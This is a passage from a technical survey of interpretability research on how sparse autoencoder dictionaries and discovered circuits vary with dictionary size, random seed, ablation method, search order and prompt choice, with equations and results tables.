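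Another view is that concepts form a hierarchy with no single correct level. "Monday" and "weekday" are both real concepts, and a dictionary's size determines which gets a latent. This view fits many cases of splitting and is the idea behind Matryoshka SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) likewise argues for learning hierarchical features. But Bricken and colleagues found that the refinement from one size to the next is "more complex than a tree", because latents merge as well as split. A blue square belongs under both "blue" and "square", so a simple hierarchy has no single place for it. A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post suggested checking whether split latents are ever active together. Latents that rarely are active together are alternatives, like the days of the week, while those that often are may be axes of a shared space, as red, green and blue are for colour.

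A more sceptical view is that latents reflect patterns in the data more than variables the model uses. The standard training objective includes only the activations, not what later layers do with them, so which concepts get their own latent depends on how often they occur and what they occur with. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionary learning is stable for features where turning one off leaves the possible values of the others unchanged. "Starts with S" and "short" fail this condition, since a word that doesn't start with S can't be "short". Makelov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 small, a simple binary property of names in the prompt was spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts that had no evident meaning as a group. The survey found no study showing that such latents have separate roles.

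This position is right about how SAEs choose their latents, but the latents can still affect what the model does. Ablating the "short" latent changed how the model spelled the word. Bricken and colleagues also found that a latent for "the" in machine-learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", while a broader one for mathematical prose raised the probability of words such as "theorem". Such results show that a direction affects the output but, as with steering vectors, they don't show that the model treats it as a single unit.

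Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. Their tests support this, since the effect of dictionary size on how well the single best latent classified texts depended on the data set. The survey reports similar trade-offs on a standard benchmark, where increasing the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automatic descriptions in every design, but worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka.

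Choosing a dictionary size by how well it suits a task is the most defensible approach, provided that the task has its own test. This works for a classifier, which we can check against labelled examples, but not for counting a model's concepts, because the count would mostly depend on the size we picked. For a safety monitor, the test has to include cases where the latent should be active but isn't. A latent that seems to detect deception may look flawless in the texts that activate it most, even though a narrower latent has absorbed the kind of deception the monitor needs to catch.

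## Random seeds in sparse autoencoder training

An SAE's latents depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights, even when the dictionary size and sparsity level are fixed. The seed can also set the order of the training activations, but most studies keep that order the same so that two runs differ only in their starting weights. The language model also stays the same, so any disagreement between the two dictionaries comes from the SAEs, whereas retraining the model could also cause disagreement.

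### Matching two dictionaries

Latent 7 in one run needn't correspond to latent 7 in another, so we first have to decide which latents to compare. The simplest way is to match each direction in one dictionary to the direction in the other with the highest cosine similarity.

This can use the same latent twice. Suppose the first dictionary has two directions in a plane, at 40° and 90°, and the second has directions at 0° and 60°. Both directions in the first are closest to the one at 60°, with cosines of 0.94 and 0.87, and the direction at 0° plays no part. One-to-one matching rules this out. It looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity,

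$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i}\cos\big(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries. The Hungarian algorithm solves this problem exactly. Here it pairs 40° with 0° and 90° with 60°, and the average cosine falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

Many studies then count a pair as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, and each direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. Two latents can both match a third and still be at right angles to each other.

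Interpreting a similarity score also requires a null, the score that unrelated dictionaries would get. Among $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$. For 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions this is about 0.16, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. The null is higher in fewer dimensions. In Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs trained on a small transformer with 128 dimensions reached an average best cosine of 0.73, which was 2.44 times the null, implying a null of about 0.30.

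*PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations. For its null baseline, it takes two random dictionaries of the same size as the real ones and applies the same matching procedure. It also compares where matched latents are active, because two latents can have similar directions but different activation patterns.

Good reconstruction can be misleading if the similarity between dictionaries isn't compared with a null. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes training runs with limited compute in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of the null.

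A null baseline of random directions assumes that directions spread evenly around the origin, but activations often don't, because their mean is far from zero. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from Pythia-160M and found that the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36. After they subtracted the mean activation, it was 0.002. A method that keeps its latents close to the data can therefore look reproducible just because all its directions lean toward the mean activation.

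### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. They then matched latents between the SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

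Only 42% of latents were shared across seeds. Most of the rest were "orphans", which the algorithm had paired with unrelated latents. The cosine similarities of the pairs formed two separate groups, so a slightly different threshold would probably give a similar figure. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one matching made almost no difference.

The shared fraction was 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Leask and colleagues found a much higher fraction, 94%, between two SAEs on GPT-2, but those SAEs were much smaller and used a different design.

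Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This fraction fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the decline better than one that falls to zero.

SAEs trained with different seeds shared fewer latents when their dictionaries were larger or more latents were active per token, and shared more when they were trained for longer. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations for each token and set the others to zero. On GPT-2, they overlapped less than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the activation values.

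Orphans can be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted which texts activate it. The average score was 0.72. One orphan scored 0.865 and responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation latent.

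Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description is weak evidence that a latent is a real unit of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose directions were random and stayed fixed during training had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The citation latent shows that a training run can miss a readable pattern, but not that the model uses that pattern as a unit.

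### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With only two runs, an orphan could be a latent that most other runs would find. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore estimated how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contained a similar direction:

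$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i^{(0)},d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The average was about 0.75. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In their tables for this setting, 45% to 52% of latents are stable and 8% to 10% are unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

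Automatic descriptions suggest that stable and unstable latents detect different kinds of pattern. Unstable latents often respond to spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among latents with good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones.

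Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents matter by setting randomly chosen latents to zero and measuring the damage. Because unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, the researchers zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one. Zeroing stable latents still did far more harm to the reconstruction, and more harm to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

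Losing the unstable latents therefore does little damage to an SAE's overall performance. But both measures average over ordinary text, so a latent that matters only in rare situations would hardly affect them.

The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many latents still got good descriptions, but few were stable across seeds, so comparing seeds revealed a problem that was not visible from the descriptions.

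### One space, different axes

When a latent from one SAE doesn't reappear in another trained with a different seed, the second SAE may have missed part of the activation space, or it may represent the same part with different axes. For example, one SAE might represent a plane with axes along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another with those axes rotated by 45 degrees. Both can represent every point in the plane exactly if coordinates can be negative or each axis has a second latent for its negative side.

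The nearest directions in this example have a cosine of 0.71, which just passes the threshold. In a space with more dimensions, the axes can be further apart. In four dimensions, one run could use the ordinary axes and the other

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

These are also at right angles to one another, but their cosines with the ordinary axes are all ½ or −½, so no latent would have a match even though the latents from both runs span the same space.

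Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The effective rank of unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions their directions fill, was between 59% and 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The $r$ main directions of the unstable latents in one run also reproduced the unstable latents in another run about as well as that run's own main directions did.

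This comparison also needs a chance baseline, because a random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would contain on average 59% of a random direction's squared length. Agreement is therefore most informative when $r$ is small.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that the mechanism can work. They generated the data in 32 dimensions from 80 random features and 20 that lay in one plane. The latents for the 80 random features reappeared in almost every run, while those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Yet the space spanned by these less stable latents was more similar between runs than chance would predict. The researchers note that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

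For an unstable latent of this kind, a claim about the space it belongs to may hold in other runs even when a claim about the latent's direction doesn't.

### When consistency is high

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, a later version of *Position*, argue that researchers can achieve high consistency by choosing the right design and settings. They measure it with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching:

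$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC}(D,D')=\frac1m\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on both Pythia-160M (16,384 latents) and Gemma 2 2B (65,536 latents). On Pythia, the most frequently active latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their counterparts, while the least frequently active averaged 0.51.

Part of the gap between this result and the 42% comes from the different measures. If half the latents matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the PW-MCC would be 0.80, but only 50% of latents would pass the 0.7 threshold. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, and these don't affect PW-MCC.

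The SAEs differed too. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose's had twice as many latents as Song and colleagues' and read from an MLP instead of the residual stream. Song and colleagues also tried several sparsity levels and reported the one with the highest consistency, which for TopK on Pythia was 20 active latents, the lowest number they tried. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with fewer active latents. Training length doesn't explain the difference, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens.

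A larger dictionary can raise or lower the share of unstable latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised that share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

The studies disagree most about which design is best:

| SAE design | PW-MCC on Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) | Stable latents on GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Unstable latents on GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) |
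|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 62% | 3% |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 81% | 0.3% |

(JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The GPT-2 figures are for SAEs with about 60 active latents.)

Dead latents, which never activate, may explain much of this disagreement. They learn little or nothing from the data, so there is no reason for them to match across seeds. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many dead or nearly dead latents, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term that revives dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung mention dead latents as a possible explanation for the conflict but don't try to settle it. Gerasimov and colleagues' standard (L1) SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with similar sparsity.

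Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Its main requirement is the spark condition, under which two different lists $z$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries never produce the same reconstruction. If two dictionaries meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, they are identical up to the order, sign and scale of their latents.

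Three directions in one plane are enough to violate the condition at $k=2$. If the latents lie along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$, we can write the point $(1,1)$ using the first two or only the last. Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial example has 20 features in a plane, so it also violates the condition and doesn't contradict the theorem.

The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. It also uses a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ activations, or about $10^{133}$ for 16,384 latents with 20 active. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Song and colleagues therefore treat their results on language models as empirical evidence, not a guarantee.

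They also tested the designs on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Sixteen random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 after being matched to the features, so the standard SAEs did hardly better than chance.

Very small dictionaries can be highly reproducible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort sentences from a model's written reasoning into types. They retrained it with five seeds and compared every pair of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) had a match above 0.7, and the average cosine was 0.886. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference from Paulo and Belrose's 30% to the small dictionary. They also averaged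 activations over whole sentences, which removes much of the detail that a large SAE would represent. The result supports a list of broad categories, but is weak evidence about the individual latents of a large SAE.

### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs as a way to make dictionaries more reproducible. Instead of letting each direction move freely, the method builds it from fixed reference points, the centres of clusters of activations. If the rows of $C$ are those centres, the dictionary is

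$$D=WC+\Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a correction of limited size. Different runs ended with similar dictionaries, and Fel and colleagues credited the constraint.

Brzozowski and Chung point out that the runs also began with the same dictionary. Each latent started exactly at one cluster centre, and every run used the same centres. The distance between the dictionaries was therefore zero before training, so their similarity at the end doesn't show that training brought them together.

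When Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M with different random weights $W$ in each run, the dictionaries converged, but more slowly than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) to the nearest latent was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK SAEs.

They also gave ordinary SAEs the shared starting point. The table shows the cosine distance after one-to-one matching, where lower means more similar, and the reconstruction score $R^2$, where higher is better:

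| SAE | Distance, images | $R^2$, images | Distance, language | $R^2$, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Ordinary SAEs with the shared starting point were more similar to each other than archetypal SAEs were, and they also reconstructed better. This is strong evidence that the agreement came from the starting point. The tests covered only photographs of rabbits and one layer of one language model, and Brzozowski and Chung didn't search for better settings. The archetypal constraint could still help elsewhere or be useful for other reasons.

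Initialising SAEs with the same seed can also affect comparisons that weren't designed to test reproducibility. Gemma Scope's creators told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed to initialise every SAE in the collection. Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to the success of a study that matched latents between layers.

### Other remedies

In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung constrain each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of 1, so training can't change the two independently. If an activation equals a latent's decoder direction, the encoder then gives that latent a value of 1 before any bias. They report better agreement across seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

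In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They tested it on TopK SAEs for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. With the penalty, the shared fraction of latents still in use rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Most of the latents, however, went out of use. In the SAE used for the steering tests, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. If 35% of those were shared, that would be about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared latents therefore rose by a much smaller factor than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the penalty reducing the dictionary to a suitable size, but they didn't compare their SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,500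 latents.

The penalty also seemed to improve steering. Steering with a latent's direction shifted the text towards the described concept in 13.0% of tests, up from 6.3%. But these figures exclude latents without a valid description, which made up 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE. Counting those as failures would lower its success rate to 8.0%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Its scores on other tests were similar to the ordinary SAE's, some higher and some lower. For example, the automatic interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while a measure of how selectively latents affect individual classes fell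 from 0.107 to 0.090.

Pooling is a good way to build a dictionary of latents that other runs would also find, but it requires several training runs and discards rare latents by design. During further training, some of the chosen latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, so less stable directions seem to help optimize the ordinary objective.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) trains SAEs whose latents have a fixed order, to reduce ambiguity in the latents' positions. One-to-one matching ignores order, so ordering can raise a matching score only if it also changes the directions the SAE learns.

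### Whether the training objective determines a dictionary

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss having many local minima where training can end up. Several different dictionaries can also be equally good, so better optimisation might not remove the disagreement.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that vary along a single direction $v$. One latent along $v$ can reconstruct any positive multiple $av$. So can the pair

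$$\tfrac12 v+\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}u\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12 v-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both latents have the activation $a$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is $av$. Another run could use a different direction $u'$, at right angles to both $v$ and $u$. Both pairs reconstruct perfectly, but a latent from one has a cosine of only ¼ with a latent from the other. The theorem shows that these cosines can be as close to zero as we like.

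If a TopK SAE can use two latents, its training does not favor the single latent along $v$ over a pair. An L1 penalty favors the single latent because its activation is $a$, while the pair's activations sum to $2a$. This may be one reason why L1 SAEs were more reproducible in two of the studies above.

Even a fixed dictionary may not determine which latents are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can meet the same limit on reconstruction error while using different latents for the same activation.

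More data helps only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B and compared their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was already close, but only 2% of latents matched by a strict standard. With 50 million, 29% did. They also prove that the dictionaries converge as the data grows if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. More data cannot ensure that the best solutions share the same features.

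*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* gives a reason to doubt that the training objective is sufficient to recover the true features. In a simplified model, the objective itself can favour merged features, split features or alternatives that depend on the seed, even with unlimited data. However, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered their artificial features almost perfectly, so the objective can be sufficient when the data are simple and the settings match them.

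Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that the standard objective lacks a requirement because it ignores what the next layer does with the activations. They propose that applying the next layer and then measuring a feature should give a combination of the dictionary's features. When this holds, a matrix describes how the features change from layer to layer. The matrix depends on the choice of features, but its eigenvalues are the same for any basis of the same space of features. Dhor and Chen prove that we can estimate these eigenvalues from data.

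A penalty based on this idea reduced the difference between eigenvalues estimated from two halves of the data by 41%. However, the eigenvalues are not a list of readable concepts, and the corresponding directions predicted the effects of ablations on indirect object identification less well than ordinary principal components did. Dhor and Chen also used the eigenvalues to test whether two models share the same structure, and the test classified two models with the same architecture but different training seeds as distinct.

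## How circuits depend on ablation, search order and data

Circuits, like SAE dictionaries, depend on how researchers look for them. To find a circuit, researchers select a small set of the network's many connections. Different search methods can produce different sets, even when the network, its coordinates and the task stay the same.

### Two ways to search

Each attention head and MLP reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream. We can treat each term as a connection, or edge, from the component that wrote it to the one that reads it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. There are far too many subsets of these edges to test them all.

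ACDC (automated circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes edges one at a time:

1. Start with the full network and a set of prompts for the task.
2. Work backwards from the output towards the input.
3. At each edge, replace the activation it carries with a substitute value, and measure how much the model's output distribution changes, using KL divergence.
4. If the change is below a threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, keep it.

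Removed edges carry the substitute value from then on, so each test depends on the earlier removals.

Testing every edge separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP), by Syed, Rager and Conmy, estimates the importance of all edges together. It uses pairs of prompts, a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$ that is similar but calls for a different answer or for none. In one pair from O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, Elon and Sam finish a meeting and Elon gives something to someone, who must be Sam. In the corrupted version a third person, Andrej, does the giving, so neither name is clearly right. EAP gives edge $e$ the score

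$$s_e=\big(a_e(x)-a_e(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}\bigg|_{x},$$

where $a_e$ is the activation that the edge carries and $M$ measures the behaviour, for example the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This estimates how much $M$ would fall if the edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt, which plays the part of a baseline. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. It then averages the scores over all pairs and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does.

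In the earlier network, where $A$ and $B$ both copy the input $X$ and the output is $A$ OR $B$, the circuit can contain $A$, $B$, both or neither, depending on the procedure. ACDC with a substitute value of 0 drops whichever of the two edges to the output it tests first, because the other is sufficient, and then keeps the second. For EAP, the output can be written as $A+B-AB$, whose slope with respect to $A$ is $1-B$. With $X=1$ as the clean prompt and $X=0$ as the corrupted one, both slopes are 0, so both edges score 0 and the circuit contains neither. In EAP-IG the slopes average ½, so both edges score ½ and the circuit contains both.

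### The substitute value

Researchers mainly use three substitute values. Zero removes everything the edge carried, but it can put later components in a state that never occurs in normal use. The average over many prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common. A value from a corrupted prompt keeps everything that prompt shares with the original, such as grammar, so the resulting circuit covers only their differences.

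This choice greatly changes the size of the circuits ACDC finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with the same threshold throughout. The circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy with corrupted values, and 2,195 edges and 88% accuracy with zeros. The larger circuits are tested under harder conditions because the rest of the network is switched off, while the smaller ones still receive a lot of information through the edges that ACDC removed.

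In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) varied the settings of EAP and EAP-IG. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the Greater-Than task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The numbers of shared edges were calculated from the circuit sizes and overlaps in the study.

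| Method and substitute value | Edges | Edges shared with the first circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, average | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, separate average for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.41 |
| EAP-IG, corrupted prompt, median score over prompts | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |
| EAP, corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.20 |

Studies usually compare circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap for the first two rows is only 16/28, or 0.57, even though every edge in the second circuit is also in the first. The fourth circuit disagrees more seriously with the first, since the two share only three edges but have almost the same error.

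On indirect object identification, the circuits for the same model had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Differences between circuits that match the model this poorly are weak evidence about whether circuits that match it well are stable.

Circuits also changed with the strength of the corruption when Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a noise level of about 0.2. Circuits found with weak and strong noise need not match, because the edges that respond to small changes in the input may differ from those that respond to large ones.

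O'Neill and Bui avoid ablation. They train a small SAE on the outputs of attention heads for about ten examples, then select the heads whose most active latent often appears only on clean prompts. On three standard tasks, the method recovered circuits found by hand at least as well as ACDC, with one exception. It needs no substitute value, but it still needs corrupted prompts and a threshold. Grading it against a circuit found by hand also assumes that the task has one correct circuit.

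### The order of the search

Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no inherent order, but ACDC goes through them by index number. Chen and colleagues changed the order of heads within each layer and kept everything else the same, including the threshold. With corrupted values, 608 edges appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits and 174 appeared in all of them. With zeros, the figures were 6,951 and 302. The edges common to all orders made up about half of an average circuit with corrupted values and 14% with zeros.

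An edge counts as common only if it survives every order, so these figures would fall further with more orders and don't measure how much two typical circuits differ. But they show that head numbering, which has no meaning, affects which edges a researcher reports. When two edges can replace each other, the search drops the one it reaches first, as also happens when input features are deleted one at a time.

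EAP scores all edges at once, so it has no search order. But Chen and colleagues found that its circuits still changed when they changed only the names in the prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. EAP's circuits also performed worse than ACDC's circuits of the same size.

### Looking for different circuits on purpose

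Chen and colleagues then searched directly for circuits with little in common. They used DiscoGP, a method that gives every edge an adjustable switch and trains the switches by gradient descent. The selected edges must do the task with all other edges at zero, and there should be few of them. After finding one circuit $R$, they trained a new set of switches with the added penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

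where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma(l_e)$, between 0 and 1, is how far the switch for edge $e$ is on. The penalty makes it costly to reuse edges from $R$.

For indirect object identification, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both were right on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two runs with different seeds overlapped by 18.5%. On the other tasks, the overlap was 5% to 11% with the penalty and 20% to 26% without it.

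They conclude that a task has many separate circuits and no essential core. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had 929 edges on average and only 11 in common, but using only those 11 edges gave the right answer on over 90% of prompts. Using only three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one late-layer attention head to the output, gave 86.7% accuracy. Removing these three edges from the twenty circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance.

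An ablation experiment gives another reason to doubt that the two circuits are independent. Removing the first circuit from the full network left over 90% of the second circuit's edges in place, along with about 30,000 others. If the second circuit worked independently, the model should still have done the task, but its accuracy fell to 46%. Either the 96 edges that the circuits share are crucial, or the other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

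Chen and colleagues reply that no single edge in the core is essential. Removing any one of its three edges from the full network leaves accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. They also found good circuits without the core when they split the task by word order. The right answer is always the first name in one half of the prompts and always the second in the other. A circuit for only one half could succeed by always choosing the name in the same position, without detecting which name is repeated. Because this task is easier, the result is weak evidence against a core for the original task.

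The paper also gives a mathematical argument for expecting multiple circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, and there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must have nearly the same effect. The proof counts each head and MLP as one edge, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. With 1,000 prompts, even two possible outputs per prompt give $2^{1000}$ combinations, so the argument doesn't show that any two circuits must match. Even if two did match, both could differ from the full model, so the support for multiple circuits comes from the paper's experiments.

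How much the circuits differ also depends on what they have to reproduce, since a more demanding target rules out more of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues ran another method, Edge Pruning, with two training objectives. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the lowest overlap between any two was 0.06. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, it was 0.34.

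### The choice of prompts

Researchers usually want a circuit for a task in general, but they find it using a limited set of prompts. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and measure how much it varies. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for the indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks. To simulate new samples, they made 100 data sets by drawing from the original prompts with replacement, and found a circuit for each.

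| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data sets for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling may look worse than using new data sets because a resampled set repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals. The errors for paraphrasing aren't comparable with the others because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. The instruction-tuned Llama's circuits had errors of about 0.75 on those prompts. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

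Part of the variation comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of ablating each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP's approximation it often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds further variation. Averaging over many prompts reduces both kinds of variation, but selecting edges by a cut-off can amplify what remains. If the cut-off is 0.50, an edge whose estimated score moves from 0.51 to 0.49 drops out of the circuit.

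Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 resampled data sets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also warn that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally good, because some of it may come from small samples and approximation error.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the wording of a prompt affects which edges the model relies on. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they searched for a circuit separately on each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. A circuit found from a mixed set of prompts therefore averages over different routes through the network, and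 its edges depend on the mix.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase the same task in endless ways. The high overlap for paraphrases in the table is consistent with this because the table compares circuits from whole data sets. If each data set contains a similar mix of templates, the averages can agree even though the templates use different edges.

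They also tested whether models trained to have few non-zero weights use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the increase may come from general reuse of the few remaining weights.

### Less noisy scores

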